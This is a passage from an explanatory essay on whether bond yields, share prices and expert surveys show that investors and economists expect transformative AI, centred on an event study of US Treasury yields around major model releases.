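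The level of interest rates reflects everything investors care about, so AI's effect is hard to isolate. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, instead looked at how yields changed when news about AI arrived. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured changes in the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected American government bonds, from up to 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

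Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after the release. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 days before the release, possibly because some outside experts already had access to the models.

To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a second test, they kept the real dates but shifted the bond data backwards or forwards in time. They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Its median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer in the weeks around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no connection with yields. These p-values are adjusted for testing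 many bonds at once.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Shifted data, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted data, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with forecasts moving closer | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with forecasts moving away | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For releases that made general AI seem closer, the pattern is hard to dismiss as chance over the shorter period, but the evidence is weaker over the longer one. The size of the change in the forecast also mattered over the shorter period, when its rank correlation with the change in ten-year inflation-protected yields was 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Over the longer period the correlation was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

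Andrews and Farboodi found that the result kept its direction when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they took their random dates from central bank meetings or other scheduled events. Leaving out any one date also changed little, but leaving out certain groups of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. This sensitivity matters because some releases came close to other large events. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

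Overlapping windows are another problem. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so an average trading day that year falls within the longer windows of about four releases. The regression can separate their effects only by assuming that every release in a group affects yields in the same way. On the other hand, an earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. When they added the 2025 releases, they found that yields had also fallen around the ones that brought forecasts closer.

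### Why AI news might lower yields

Taken literally, the formula r = ρ + θg implies that each release made investors more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with θ equal to 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the annual probability investors assigned to extinction or a world without scarcity by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to about 1.5 points of annual growth or 2.9 points of annual probability. For the second figure to hold, investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, which seems far too high for people who were still buying thirty-year bonds.

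They also test whether changing fears of extinction could be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds are equally worthless if nobody is alive to collect, so a change in that risk alone would leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. But ordinary bonds rose in price relative to protected ones at maturities of nine years and more, so something else must have changed, possibly long-run inflation expectations.

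Maresca's account, in which AI makes bond buyers poorer relative to shareholders, fits the fall in yields without requiring lower expected growth. In a more optimistic version that Ricardo Caballero proposed in 2026, gains from an AI boom go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of them, and this extra saving pushes interest rates down. Consumption can still rise for everyone. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, gives some support to explanations based on who gains from AI. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run, possibly because investors expect the profits from closed models to go to fewer people.

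The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a fiscal explanation. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that good news about AI makes the American government's debts look easier to repay, because faster growth brings in more tax. Investors then accept lower yields because the bonds seem safer. If this were the main reason for lower yields, the price of insurance against a government default should also fall, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price.

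Precautionary saving is another possible explanation. If AI makes the future less predictable, people may save more in case they lose their jobs, which lowers interest rates. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* predicts that precautionary saving and better public finances will hold rates down over the medium term, even if AI eventually raises growth. PIMCO manages bond funds, which gain when yields fall. Part of its evidence comes from Andrews and Farboodi's study. In their model, uncertainty about consumption plays almost no role in the result, though this conclusion depends on strong simplifying assumptions.

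Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) responds to the interest-rate argument by pointing out that economic growth can take different forms. In the simple formula, growth means more of the same goods, so an extra dollar matters less as people get richer. But if AI leads to new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, someone might want more money in 2050 than they would if shops still sold only what they sell today. Growth of this kind need not raise interest rates much, and might even lower them.

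None of these theories explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even the bad news was fairly good. The probability on a different Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 encouraging releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. Nearly all of this difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability has been above 95% since then and has had little room to rise.

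The study is better evidence that investors pay attention to AI than of what they expect from it. It makes complete inattention a less likely explanation for low real rates. It also weakens the original argument from low rates, because if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields don't show that investors expect little from AI.

### What share prices add

A Singularity would push share prices up by raising future profits, and down by raising the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. Share prices are therefore a less clear guide than interest rates to whether investors expect one, even though AI companies' values have risen so much.

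A fund that owns a fixed fraction of the economy pays dividends that grow at the same rate as output. Its price is its yearly dividend divided by r − g. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, r − g is 1%, so the fund costs 100 times its dividend whether growth is 2% or 20%. If θ is 2, raising growth from 2% to 20% lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to about 5 times. If θ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. Fear of extinction lowers it in every case. Chow and colleagues therefore consider shares a much less reliable guide than real interest rates.

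Individual companies' share prices are even harder to interpret, because Nvidia can become more valuable by winning profits from other firms, even if the economy grows at its usual rate. Around the 30 releases, neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved much differently than they would around random dates, except for short periods early in the event window.

Spending by technology companies may be a more direct sign of what their managers expect. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, which combines the investment plans of large American technology firms with industry forecasts. It infers high expected GDP growth, but with great uncertainty. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the bond market. Managers who build data centres may be more optimistic about AI than the average saver. A company may also invest because it fears losing business to a rival, whatever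 it expects for growth in the whole economy.

### What economists and AI researchers have said

Chow and colleagues summarise several surveys from before the end of 2023. The table gives the main results.

| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers, published 2018 | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | Median 2061 |
| 738 AI researchers, 2022 | The same question | Median about 2059 |
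| The 2022 survey of AI researchers | How likely is human-level AI to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power? | Median 10% |
| AI researchers and economists, unpublished in 2023 | When will machines reach human-level intelligence? | AI researchers: before 2050; economists: after 2070 |
| European economists, 2023 | How will AI affect world growth over the next decade? | 64%: it will rise to 4–6%; 36%: unchanged |

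Only the Centre for Macroeconomics, in the last survey, asked about growth. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, so most of these economists chose an answer that implied a considerable acceleration, though far short of a Singularity. The wording exaggerates their optimism, because someone who expected growth of 3.5% had to choose between "unchanged" and an increase to at least 4%. Many who chose the increase added that they expected a smaller one. The ten-year horizon also leaves out most of the period in which AI researchers expected machines to match people.

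Economists expected human-level AI at least twenty years later than AI researchers did. This is a disagreement about technology, which AI researchers should know more about. Economists are better placed to judge how much growth would follow, but the surveys in the table didn't include a question about what would happen if machines could do all human work. An economist who expects such machines in 2075 might also expect output to explode the year after. Acemoglu's low forecast also depends on his doubt that AGI is near.

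Selection may affect both groups. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and invited researchers with strong views may be more likely to reply. Chow and colleagues note that the 10% figure for extinction covers only researchers who chose to answer. Economists may be biased the other way, because their training draws on two centuries of steady growth. The survey of growth forecasts that Davidson examined may have added to this bias by giving experts only twentieth-century data.

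The wording of a survey question can change the answers as much as the respondents' expertise does. Chow and colleagues report that the gap between economists and AI researchers depended on how the surveyors phrased the question. "Every task better and more cheaply" is also a stricter standard than human-level intelligence, since a system could match people intellectually and still cost too much to replace a plumber. This may partly explain why the AI researchers' median date was before 2050 in one survey and around 2060 in the others.

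Earlier forecasts give little reason to trust any particular date. Good and Simon expected human-level machines decades too early. More recent forecasters have often moved their dates closer to the present. Between the 2018 and 2022 surveys, the median moved by only two or three years, but Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. On Metaculus, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose steeply in the first half of 2022 and again after the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts that change this quickly depend heavily on the latest demonstration. The surveys in the table also predate AI agents that can work alone for hours.

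Even on Metaculus, where volunteers continually update their forecasts, economic growth has attracted little interest. By June 2026, more than 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive, but only 144 had forecast when, if ever, world output would grow by more than 30% in a single year.
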